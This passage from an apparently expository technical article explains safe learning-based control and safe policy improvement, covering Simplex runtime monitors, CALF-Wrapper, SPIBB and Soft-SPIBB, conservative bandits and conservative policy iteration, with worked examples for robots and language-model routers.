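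The front zones prevented a collision when the rover drove towards a wall at close to top speed. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 0.1 s. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's commands, raising the rover's maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover weaved more, and the monitor repeatedly slowed it, but it finished the course without an emergency stop. Nesti and colleagues do not report how often each test succeeded, so these demonstrations do not provide an estimate of the failure rate.

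### Replacing the learned component

Builders want to prove a Simplex system safe once and then retrain its learned component as often as they wish. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when such a proof still holds after retraining, and showed that a widely used way of certifying actions invalidates the reasoning behind it.

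The faulty practice is to test each proposed action separately, for instance with a test that lets an unsafe action through 5% of the time. Many learned components propose another action after a rejection, or submit several at once. Suppose every available action is unsafe and the test's errors are independent. The chance that at least one unsafe action gets through k attempts is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k,$$

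which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. The increase is smaller if the test tends to make the same error every time, and it disappears if the errors are identical. But a new version that simply makes more attempts can make the system far more dangerous, although the test is as accurate as before.

The remedy is to certify a whole set of allowed actions before looking at any proposal. If the set contains no unsafe action, the learned component can do no harm however it chooses. If it does contain one, a hostile component could pick it. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst-case chance of executing an unsafe proposal therefore equals the chance that the set contains one. Over T decisions,

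$$P(\text{violation})\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\alpha_t+\eta,$$

where ᾱₜ limits the chance of an unsafe action in the set at step t, and η limits the chance that the safety proof for the verified controller fails. The learned component does not appear in the bound, so the guarantee survives any replacement, even in the middle of a run. Two conditions apply. Anything outside the set must trigger the verified controller, with no other route from the learned component to the motors. And the component's current proposals must not influence which actions the set contains.

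The sum can grow quickly, because a machine that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. Keeping the total below 1% for that hour means averaging no more than about one error in 3.6 million decisions. Wan and colleagues suggest computing the set by a fixed calculation, which leaves uncertainty about the machine's state as the only source of statistical error. Engineers can then bound that error once for the whole run.

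Nesti and colleagues' machines do not fully meet this standard. The researchers made the rover's side zones smaller to avoid needless stops in a corridor about two metres wide, partly because their network could not command speeds above 1 m/s. A faster network would invalidate that reasoning, as would the attack they simulated. The evidence that the pendulum is safe without a prediction step comes partly from tests with one network, so a more erratic replacement would need new tests.

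Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any monitor can achieve with poor sensors. Suppose two states call for different safe decisions but produce sensor readings whose total variation (TV) distance is at most δ. Then

$$\bar\alpha+\beta+\delta\ge 1,$$

where ᾱ is the risk of allowing an unsafe action and 1 − β is the required usefulness, roughly how often the monitor must permit an action that is in fact safe. For example, if fog makes a wall at 35 m look exactly like one at 45 m, δ is zero. A monitor that wrongly lets the car continue at most 5% of the time at 35 m can then let it continue at most 5% of the time at 45 m.

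### A wrapper that uses a learned value estimate

Calculating a recoverable region requires a model of the machine. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement with CALF-Wrapper, a rule for switching between a learned policy and a baseline that reliably reaches some goal. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) published an expanded version under the same title.

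The rule uses the critic, a neural network trained alongside the learned policy to estimate the return from each state. The wrapper stores a reference value, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. At each step it applies the learned policy if

$$\hat v(s_t)\ge v^{\dagger}_t+\nu\quad\text{or}\quad U_t<\rho_t,$$

where v̂ is the critic's estimate, v† the reference value, ν a fixed minimum improvement, U a random number between 0 and 1, and ρ a probability that shrinks over time. Otherwise the baseline acts. If the estimate has improved by at least ν, it becomes the new reference. With a reference of −100 and a minimum improvement of 1, for instance, an estimate of −98 lets the learned policy act and raises the reference to −98. An estimate of −97.5 at the next step is not enough, so the baseline acts unless the random number is below ρ. In the 2026 version, the baseline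 also normally takes over once the system reaches the goal.

The main theorem assumes that the baseline reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from every starting state, and that the critic's estimates have an upper limit. Under these assumptions, the wrapped system also reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε. Each improvement raises the reference by at least ν, so the upper limit allows only finitely many improvements. The random acceptances also stop eventually, because their probabilities have a finite sum. Once both have stopped, the baseline acts alone and reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from whatever state the learned policy has left the system in.

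Simplex's main problem is when to switch, and assuming that the baseline can succeed from every state removes it. Every state is then recoverable, so no switch can come too late. This assumption does not hold for a car that might hit a wall, and Malaniya and colleagues state that their method does not prevent collisions or other constraint violations.

The theorem holds even if the critic is inaccurate. With random noise 200 times as large as ν added to the critic's estimates, the wrapper still reached the goal in every trial on all four simulated tasks, but on two of them the return fell almost to the baseline's. This is probably because one large positive error raises the reference so far that later estimates rarely exceed it.

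The theorem also sets no useful deadline. On the pendulum task, ν was 0.0155 and the upper limit was zero. If the critic's first estimate were −100, the rule would permit up to 6,450 improvements, far more than the 200 steps in an episode. The theorem therefore does not explain the success rates within an episode, which are experimental findings.

The table shows average returns (higher is better) over 100 trials in the setting that Malaniya and colleagues recommend, where random acceptance alone selects the learned policy on about a tenth of steps. The baseline and the wrapper reached the goal in every trial shown.

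| Task | Baseline alone | Wrapper, poorly trained policy | Wrapper, well-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | −373 | −376 | −203 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | −763 | −614 | −481 |
| Steer an underwater vehicle | −660 | −1,889 | −498 |
| Collect treasure with a robot | −30 | −116 | 33 |

With a well-trained policy, the wrapper beats the baseline on all four tasks. It also helps the learned policy, which on its own reached the goal in 77% of the pendulum trials and 92% of the cart trials. With a poorly trained policy, the underwater vehicle still reaches its goal, but its losses are nearly three times those of the baseline alone. The wrapper therefore preserves the ability to reach the goal but does not guarantee a better return than the baseline, so an operator who cares about the return has to measure it before switching the wrapper on.

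Giving the learned policy more freedom can also keep the agent from reaching its goal in time. In a setting where random acceptance covered at least 70% of steps, the treasure robot reached its goal in only 6% of trials, even with the well-trained policy. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the robot eventually arrives, because the trials ended after 1,000 steps.

### Needless switches, repeated switches and missing baselines

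A monitor that underestimates the recoverable region takes control away too early. If engineers set the car's monitor for a wet road, it brakes at 82 m even on a dry one, and the better controller goes unused for much of the drive. Estimating the region more accurately reduces this problem but takes more analysis. Shrinking the safety zones, as the rover's designers did, recovers performance but gives up some protection.

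Near the boundary, small fluctuations can make the monitor switch back and forth many times a second. This wears out motors, and alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each is stable alone. The pendulum's separate thresholds of 1 and 0.1 prevent rapid switching. A minimum time between switches also helps, but it must never keep the new controller in charge when danger is near. Engineers can also blend the two controllers' commands gradually, but the commands may cancel out, as when one controller steers left around an obstacle, the other steers right, and the average steers the machine into it.

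For many tasks there is no verified controller to return to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as a safety layer for vehicles and robots that use large language models. It favours concentrating formal proof on parts whose correctness engineers can specify, because large, open-ended models are very hard to verify formally. Engineers can specify a rule such as "keep two metres from any obstacle", but nobody has an equivalent rule for a good research summary or sound advice, so there is nothing to prove or for a monitor to check.

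Language systems can still fall back to an earlier version, as with MonoScale's ban and OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025, but this baseline is weaker because it has a track record rather than a proof. Switching in time is also harder, because an agent can leave the recoverable region in a single step. For example, restoring an earlier version cannot recall a confidential file that the agent has already sent to the wrong person.

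## SPIBB: keeping the old behaviour where data are scarce

MonoScale bans a new agent from every task, and a Simplex monitor switches the whole machine to the verified controller. A fallback can also keep the old behaviour only where there is too little evidence to change it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proposed such a method, SPIBB, for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards.

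SPIBB is meant for operators who cannot try a new policy before they release it. In crop management, for example, the result of a decision may take years to appear. The operators have only a fixed set of records from the time when the baseline was in charge. Each record contains a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. From these they want a new policy π that satisfies

$$P\big(J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_b)-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

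where J is the expected return, π_b the baseline, ζ a tolerated loss and δ the accepted chance of a larger loss.

### Why ordinary learning fails on recorded data

The obvious method is to use the records to estimate where each action leads and what reward it brings, then compute the best policy for that estimated model. But the baseline takes some actions very rarely, so even a large dataset may contain only one or two attempts at them.

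Suppose ten actions each succeed 30% of the time and the records contain one attempt at each. There is a 97% chance that at least one attempt succeeded. If one did, the model's estimated success rate for that action is 100%, and a method that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose it or another action that succeeded on its only attempt, even though the true rate is 30%.

Laroche and colleagues saw this on a 25-square grid, where a program had to reach the opposite corner and moved in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline had an expected return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Over 100,000 repetitions with fresh data, ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies. Some of these came from very large datasets, even though the grid has only 100 combinations of square and action.

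### The count threshold

SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the records for each situation. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

The following invented example shows a router choosing among three plans for one type of question, with N set to 20.

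| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Times tried | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Successes in the records | 30 | 21 | 4 |
| Estimated success rate | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| True success rate | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Probability after ordinary learning | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Probability after SPIBB | 0% | 95% | 5% |

The baseline succeeds 53% of the time. Ordinary learning switches entirely to plan C and falls to 40%, while SPIBB reaches 59%. But if plan C really did succeed 80% of the time, SPIBB's caution would limit it to 61%, while ordinary learning would reach 80%.

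When a task has several steps, an action's value also depends on what the policy does later. The algorithm therefore estimates each action's value under the current policy, applies the rule in every situation, and repeats this until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but never raise it. If plan C had succeeded only once in five attempts, the variant would have moved plan C's 5% to plan B. The variant has no safety theorem, but it did better than the original in most of their experiments. This is partly because a decent baseline mostly takes good actions, so the ones it rarely takes tend to be worse than average. The original did slightly better when a random policy collected the data.

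### What the safety theorem is worth

The theorem for the original version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy loses no more than

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|X||A|2^{|X|}}{\delta}}-\big[\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_b)\big].$$

Here V_max is the largest possible size of the return, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter, and it appears because errors in the model accumulate over those steps. The term 2^|X| comes from bounding the errors in all the next-situation probabilities at once. The term in brackets is the improvement that the estimated model predicts, which offsets part of the possible loss.

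An earlier theorem required N records of every combination of situation and action, which real datasets almost never have. With SPIBB, the operators choose N, and the policy copies the baseline for any combination with fewer than N records, so the guarantee no longer depends on how often the rarest combination was recorded.

The theorem's guarantee is still extremely weak at practical values of N. For the 25-square grid, with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and N = 20, the first part of the formula is about 128. Returns on that grid lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem rules out nothing. Reducing the first part to 0.1 would require an N of about 33 million.

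Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, made a similar calculation for a simulated boat that earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall. The task has 25 situations and five actions. They allowed a loss of 8 from a baseline that scores 29.5, and reported a required N of 1,832,114 for δ = 0.05. That figure corresponds to δ = 0.95, and the correct one for δ = 0.05 is about 2.07 million. Even with that much data, the guaranteed score would be only 21.5, compared with 20.7 for choosing actions at random.

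### Results with small thresholds

In the experiments N is usually between 3 and 20, so the case for SPIBB is empirical. On the grid, Laroche and colleagues measured the average return over the worst 1% of runs. With N = 20, both versions of SPIBB stayed safe by this measure and came close to the best possible return on large datasets. RaMDP, a competing method that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions, did as well on average but fell below the baseline in its worst runs on small datasets.

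Another experiment used randomly generated tasks with 50 situations and four actions. When the baseline was 90% of the way from random to optimal performance, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. When it was only 10% of the way, ordinary learning was safe too and did better than SPIBB on small datasets. SPIBB is therefore most useful when the baseline is good.

The hard threshold is a crude feature of the method, since an action with 19 records is frozen and one with 20 can take over completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with an error budget ε for each situation:

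$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,|\pi(a\mid x)-\pi_b(a\mid x)|\le\varepsilon.$$

The error e(x,a) shrinks with the square root of the count, so moving probability to or from a rarely tried action uses more of the budget. If all the errors were equal, the budget would limit total variation (TV) in each situation. Soft-SPIBB is a trust region around the baseline that is tighter where data are scarce, unlike methods that limit the size of a whole update regardless of the amount of data.

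In the three-plan example, if e is one over the square root of the count and ε is 0.1, Soft-SPIBB moves about 17 percentage points from plan A to plan C, which has the highest estimate. True accuracy falls from 53% to 51%. The soft rule can act on a lucky estimate that the hard rule would ignore, but the budget keeps the loss small.

Both methods need the baseline's probabilities, which may not have been recorded if people made the original decisions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimated them from the records as the share of times each action was taken in each situation. They proved that this adds a term to the possible loss. The term shrinks as the number of recorded runs grows, but no choice of N can reduce it.

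They compared the methods on a simulated helicopter that must stop near a target. The helicopter's position and speed never repeat exactly, so they counted nearby records, giving closer ones more weight. They used a neural network to estimate the baseline. The table shows averages over 1,000 datasets of each size. The true baseline scores 2.27.

| Method | Return, 3,000 records | Runs above baseline | Return, 10,000 records | Runs above baseline |
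|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep learning | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |
| RaMDP | 0.37 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 87.6% |
| SPIBB | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| Soft-SPIBB | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100.0% |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |

These large differences favour copying the baseline. When data are scarce, an estimated baseline weakens the protection because the policy falls back to an imperfect copy. With 3,000 records, the copy alone scored only 1.47.

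The researchers chose N and ε after testing many values in the simulator, an advantage that operators with only records would not have. This matters less for Soft-SPIBB, which was fairly insensitive to the choice.

### A failed proof and an unsafe baseline

Nadjahi and colleagues presented Soft-SPIBB as provably safe, but Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof relies on an assumption that often fails. The assumption is that the average error at the next step is at most κ times the error at the current step, for some κ below 1/γ.

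Suppose an action leads equally often to n situations. Each receives about 1/n of the records, so the average error there is at least √n times as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption already fails at n = 2, because √2 is greater than 1/0.95. On random tasks like those in the original experiments, Scholl and colleagues could not find any baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption with γ above 0.6.

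They repaired the method by requiring that the new policy's choices look at least as good as the baseline's, judging by the recorded returns. The repaired version has a valid guarantee. On the boat task, they set it to allow a loss of at most 8, and none of 10,000 runs lost more. But with 10,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 29.7, barely above the baseline's 29.5. With a million steps, the worst 1% averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a tighter error estimate, while the best possible policy scores 43.1. The best-performing SPIBB variant in their main comparison was a different one, which has no guarantee.

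Recent work has tried to reduce the data needed. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), for instance, uses known structure in the task.

Another weakness is that copying the baseline also copies its faults. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen address this in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) with a shield, which removes actions that are too likely to end in a known unsafe situation. They use the records to calculate a range for each transition probability, assume the worst values in that range, and apply the shield to both the baseline and the new policy. The operators must know which situations are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

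Galesloot and colleagues ran each of four tasks 1,000 times. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 situations, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. However, at least half of each baseline's choices were random, so the shield had a lot of dangerous behaviour to remove. A shield would probably add less to a baseline that operators already trust.

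### A new agent has a count of zero

An agent that has just joined a team has a count of zero in the records, so SPIBB copies the baseline's probability of calling it, which is also zero. MonoScale's conservative lift gives the same result. Soft-SPIBB also keeps the probability at zero, because the error for an untried action is infinite and any change would exceed the budget.

Estimating the baseline creates a loophole. Simão and colleagues give every action the same probability in situations that never occur in the records. A new agent on the list would therefore receive an equal share of the work in those situations unless operators took it off the list first. Scholl and colleagues made a similar correction to DUIPI, which penalises uncertain actions. They set the probability of never-tried actions to zero wherever possible, and DUIPI's results improved strongly.

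A language-model router rarely receives the same question twice, so almost every exact count would be zero or one. Operators would have to count by type of question instead, and the theorem does not cover errors in that grouping.

More records of the old team would not help, because none would involve the new agent, so the evidence has to come from deliberate trials. MonoScale runs them on practice tasks, where failures don't affect users, but these tasks may differ from real questions. Trials on real questions avoid that mismatch but expose users to the failures.

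### Paying for trials out of a budget

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, worked out how to limit that cost. They imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. In each round it chooses one option and sees only that option's reward. The default option has a known average reward μ₀, and the company accepts a loss of at most a share α. After every round t, the budget must not be negative:

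$$Z_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}-(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\ge 0,$$

where μ with subscript I_s is the average reward of the option chosen in round s. A round with the default adds αμ₀ to the budget, and a trial that earns nothing costs (1 − α)μ₀.

Suppose a router is right 60% of the time (μ₀ = 0.6) and its operators accept a 5% loss (α = 0.05). Each ordinary question adds 0.03 to the budget, and each worthless trial uses 0.57. After 1,000 ordinary questions the budget is 30, enough for 52 worthless trials. If the new agent were right half the time, each trial would use only 0.07, and the same budget would allow 428. Trying an agent that is right at least 57% of the time doesn't reduce the budget.

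The operators do not know the new agent's success rate in advance, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses confidence intervals. It first selects the option with the highest plausible reward, which favours options with few trials. It then recalculates the budget using the lowest plausible reward for every non-default option, including those chosen in past rounds. If the budget would stay at or above zero, the algorithm tries the selected option; otherwise it uses the default.

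A new agent's lowest plausible reward starts at zero, so the algorithm counts its first trials as earning nothing, even if the agent is excellent. With the simplest interval in the paper and 95% confidence, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time needs about 46 trials before its lowest plausible reward rises above zero. The algorithm then counts some reward for the earlier trials too, so the router can try the agent more often.

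Conservative UCB sends a larger share of questions to the new agent as the evidence improves. Sending a random 5% would meet the same limit on average, but the share would stay at 5% however well the agent did, and the operators would still have to decide when to end the test.

Wu and colleagues measure the cost of caution by regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. For n rounds and K alternatives, with high probability regret grows no faster than

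$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where L grows very slowly with n. The first term is the usual cost of learning, and the second is the price of the constraint. Halving α doubles that price. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In simulations with a default reward of 0.5 and a best alternative of 0.6, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the same algorithm without the constraint.

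The guarantee covers average rewards, not the rewards users actually receive. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that it is impossible to guarantee that actual reward will never fall below the baseline's. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) enforces a percentage limit on actual rewards, but it assumes that the default earns a fixed reward, unlike a router that is right 60% of the time.

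*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the budget to choices that vary from round to round, as a router's questions do. It also notes that baseline data may be informative about only a limited range of actions, so knowing the old team's performance precisely may reveal little about a new agent.

Some newer guarantees are stricter but do not fit a newly added agent. According to *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), Müller and colleagues showed in 2025 how to keep the total expected loss against the baseline below a constant, however long the trials continue. Their result assumes that the baseline chooses every action with positive probability, but the baseline never chooses an agent that has just joined.

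A budget of this kind also treats all failures as equal. In Wu and colleagues' random-reward model, mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a trial that deletes a customer's files uses up no more of the budget than one that returns a wrong answer. Because the limit applies to the total, all 52 worthless trials could also fall on the same small group of users. Operators who care about either problem need separate limits on what the new agent may do and on which questions it may receive.

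## Conservative policy iteration: mixing in a new policy a little at a time

SPIBB makes one update from a fixed set of records. Operators who can collect new data after each update can instead improve a policy in many small steps, but they need to know how small a safe step is. Kakade and Langford (2002) answered this in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* with conservative policy iteration, an algorithm that gives a new policy only a small share of the decisions at each update.

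### How a greedy update can fail

Ordinary policy iteration repeatedly estimates how good each action is under the current policy, then switches entirely to the policy that picks the action with the highest estimate in every situation. This switch, called a greedy update, never lowers performance if the estimates are exact, but it can if they are approximate.

The earlier router, which scores 0.54, searches on 10% of questions. When it searches, it usually picks the document agent, which is always right, over the code agent, which is always wrong.

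Searching looks good because nine searches in ten succeed. But only one question in a hundred reaches the code agent, so there is little data on it, and the estimates could wrongly rank it above the document agent. If they do, the greedy policy searches on every question, always picks the code agent, and scores 0. The error hardly mattered under the old policy, which rarely had to choose between the two agents.

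Kakade and Langford cite a bound showing that if the estimated values are wrong by at most e in every situation, a greedy update can lower performance by up to 2γe/(1 − γ). On a scale from 0 to 1 with γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 allows a loss of 0.9. The bound depends on the largest error in any situation, but training usually reduces the average error.

In *A Natural Policy Gradient*, Kakade (2002) reproduced a collapse in performance in the game Tetris. Greedy updates greatly improved the score and then made it much worse, and Kakade had no explanation. A method that took smaller steps improved more slowly but did not collapse. The lecture slides *Approximate Policy Iteration And Performance Difference Lemma* describe one way such failures arise. Estimates fitted to the situations the old policy encounters can be arbitrarily wrong in those the new policy encounters. Refitting them to the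 new situations can make them wrong in the old ones, so the policy may swing back and forth.

### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford multiply every return by 1 − γ. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a policy's score J then also lies between 0 and R. In these units, the advantage of action a in situation s is

$$A_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s')]-V_\pi(s),$$

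where r is the reward, s′ the next situation and V_π(s) the old policy's score when it starts from s.

Now follow a new policy π′ and add up the old policy's advantages along the way, with the usual discount:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\;\to\;(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t+\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t+1}V_\pi(s_{t+1})-\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t V_\pi(s_t),$$

where the arrow means that the two sides have the same average. The last two sums cancel except for the first term, −V_π(s₀). What remains is the new policy's score minus the old one's. The performance difference lemma expresses this gain through d_π′, the new policy's state distribution:

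$$(1-\gamma)\,\big[J(\pi')-J(\pi)\big]=\sum_s d_{\pi'}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

The gain is therefore the old policy's advantages, averaged over the situations the new policy visits. In the router example, which has two steps and no discounting, searching has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36, and picking the code agent after a search has an advantage of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The greedy policy does both every time, so its score changes by 0.36 − 0.9 = −0.54, from 0.54 to 0.

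Operators can estimate the advantages from the old policy's runs, and they know what the new policy would choose in each situation. But they cannot measure the new policy's state distribution, d_π′, without running that policy. The surrogate objective therefore uses the old policy's state distribution, so it counts the code agent's −0.9 on only 10% of questions and predicts a gain of 0.27.

The size of the update limits how far the state distribution can move. Achiam (2016) proved in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* that the total variation (TV) distance between two policies' state distributions is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average TV distance between their choices. With γ = 0.9, changing 1% of the choices shifts the state distribution by at most 9%.

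### Mixing the two policies

Kakade and Langford's update keeps the old policy for most decisions:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s).$$

At each decision, the system follows the greedy policy π′ with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Its action distribution therefore differs from the old policy's by a total variation distance of at most α in every situation, so α sets the size of a trust region.

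For the router, the mixture's score is 0.54 + 0.27α − 0.81α².

| α | Searches | Picks document agent after a search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 0.54 |
| 1/6 | 25% | 75% | 0.5625 |
| 1/3 | 40% | 60% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The greedy policy scores 0 on its own but improves the router when it makes a sixth of the decisions. The gain grows with α because after each extra search, the old policy usually chooses the agent and chooses well. The harm grows with α² because the greedy policy must make two decisions to cause it, first searching where the old policy would have answered and then picking the code agent.

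This works only if the system chooses between the policies separately at each decision. Operators who release a new version to a sixth of their users choose once per user or per question. Such a release limits the damage from a bad policy but cannot turn that policy into an improvement. The router would score 5/6 × 0.54 = 0.45, and no share of users would raise the average above 0.54.

### The largest guaranteed gain

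The proof for longer tasks uses the same idea. The old policy's own choices have an average advantage of zero, so at each step the mixture's average advantage is α times that of π′. The probability that the system has followed the old policy at every step before step t is (1 − α)^t, and in that case situations arise as often as they did under the old policy. Otherwise, the system has followed π′ at least once and may be in a situation that the old policy rarely visits. This case has probability 1 − (1 − α)^t, or about αt when α is small.

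Let 𝔸 be the average advantage of π′ over the old policy's situations, and let ε be the largest average advantage of π′ in any single situation, ignoring its sign. An unfamiliar situation can make the advantage of π′ at most 2ε worse than expected. Adding up the steps gives

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ge\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

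Since ε is at most R and γ is below 1, the gain is also at least

$$\frac{\alpha\,\mathbb{A}}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2\alpha^2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This expression peaks where its slope is zero:

$$\alpha=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{4R},\qquad\text{guaranteed gain}=\frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{8R}.$$

With γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1 and an average advantage of 0.1, the best α is 0.1 × 0.1 / 4 = 0.0025. The new policy makes one decision in 400, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above an α of 0.005, this simplified bound no longer guarantees any gain. After 277 updates of this size towards the same policy, that policy would make half the decisions.

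Even this tiny step assumes a large advantage. Because Kakade and Langford multiply returns by 1 − γ, their advantage of 0.1 means that changing a single decision raises the total return by 1, as much as the largest possible reward. The lecture slides *Conservative Policy Iteration* don't scale returns, so an advantage of 0.1 there is only 0.01 in Kakade and Langford's units, which cuts the safe α to 0.00025. The slides' formula gives 0.00028 because it keeps a factor of γ that the simplified bound drops.

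The steps are so small partly because the bound has to cover the worst possible task. For the two-step router, the same argument bounds the harm at 1.8α², while the true harm is 0.81α², and gives an α of 7.5%. Longer tasks require smaller steps because one unfamiliar situation can affect many later decisions. Kakade and Langford report that their full bound can be exact for a task with only two situations, so guaranteeing larger steps requires knowing more about the task.

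### When the algorithm stops

The full algorithm also has to estimate 𝔸. Operators choose a tolerance τ and repeat four steps.

1. A learning method proposes a policy whose average advantage is within τ of the highest possible.
2. Trial runs estimate that advantage to within τ/3.
3. If the estimate is below 2τ/3, the algorithm stops and keeps the current policy.
4. Otherwise it mixes in the proposed policy, using the estimate minus τ/3 to calculate α.

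An estimate of at least 2τ/3 means that the true advantage is at least τ/3, so each update raises the score by at least τ²/(72R). The score cannot exceed R, so the algorithm must stop within 72R²/τ² rounds. With R = 1, this bound is 7,200 rounds for a tolerance of τ = 0.1 and 720,000 for τ = 0.01.

The method also needs many trial runs. The statistical inequality that Kakade and Langford use implies that a task with two actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and an overall failure probability of 5% would need about 360,000 runs per round.

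With the chosen probability, every update improves the score, and when the algorithm stops, no policy has an average advantage of 2τ or more over the current policy's situations. This does not mean that the final policy is close to the best one. The best policy may spend most of its time in situations that the current policy rarely reaches. Its lead can be as large as

$$\frac{2\tau}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{d_{\pi}(s)},$$

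where π* is the best policy. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the first factor is 0.2. If the best policy reaches some situation ten times as often as the current one, the bound is at least 2, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1.

A policy may never reach the situations where it could improve. In one of Kakade and Langford's examples, a chain of 50 situations, an agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. To reduce this problem, they start the trial runs from a restart distribution, a broad set of situations that the operators choose.

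With broad starting points, the guarantee of monotonic improvement covers only the score from those starting points, so performance on real tasks could fall. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that an update cannot always improve both. Starting from real tasks avoids that risk but gives a weaker guarantee about the final policy.

The choice also matters when a new agent joins a team, because the old router's runs never include that agent. Operators could start some trial runs right after a call to the new agent, if they can recreate that situation in a test environment.

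### Mixtures of neural networks

An exact mixture is awkward to store and run. After 100 updates, the system must keep every network needed to reproduce the original policy and 100 greedy ones. Old mistakes also fade slowly, since each update replaces only a share α of the previous policy. Schulman and colleagues call mixtures "unwieldy and restrictive in practice" and replace the mixture weight with a divergence between the old and new policies.

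*Deep Conservative Policy Iteration* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2019) keeps the mixture but trains a single network to imitate it. At each update, the network learns to match a blend of an earlier copy of itself and the current greedy policy by minimising the KL divergence from the blend to the network. A second network estimates the value of each action. The method varies α during training, taking larger steps when the estimated advantage is large compared with the estimated values. This follows Kakade and Langford's formula, with a tunable constant in place of their factor of 1/4.

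With these changes, the original guarantee no longer holds, because the imitation is imperfect, the value estimates are only partly updated at each step, and much of the data comes from older policies. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Vieillard and colleagues compared it with DQN, a standard method that acts greedily on a network's value estimates.

The first task was to balance a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. Over 50 random seeds, the conservative method settled at an average of about 480 steps, with a standard deviation of about 20. DQN settled at about 300, with a standard deviation of about 200. The difference is far too large to be luck, but Vieillard and colleagues searched for a good step size for their own method and did not tune DQN for this task.

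In tests with a constant α, a value of 0.001 made learning much more stable but slow, and larger values made it faster but less stable. Even with α = 1, where the network imitates only the greedy policy, learning was slightly more stable than with DQN, so some of the benefit comes from the imitation rather than the mixture.

The conservative method collected more reward than DQN over the course of training in 15 of 20 Atari games. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Scores more than doubled on some games, but learning did not become stable as it had on the pole-balancing task. Vieillard and colleagues had chosen large steps to save computing time.

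Vieillard and colleagues also used the mixture only to train the Atari agents. When acting, the agents picked the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random moves, because this gave better scores than acting on the mixture. The results suggest that mixing can improve what a network learns, but they are not evidence that acting on a mixture prevents sudden drops in performance.

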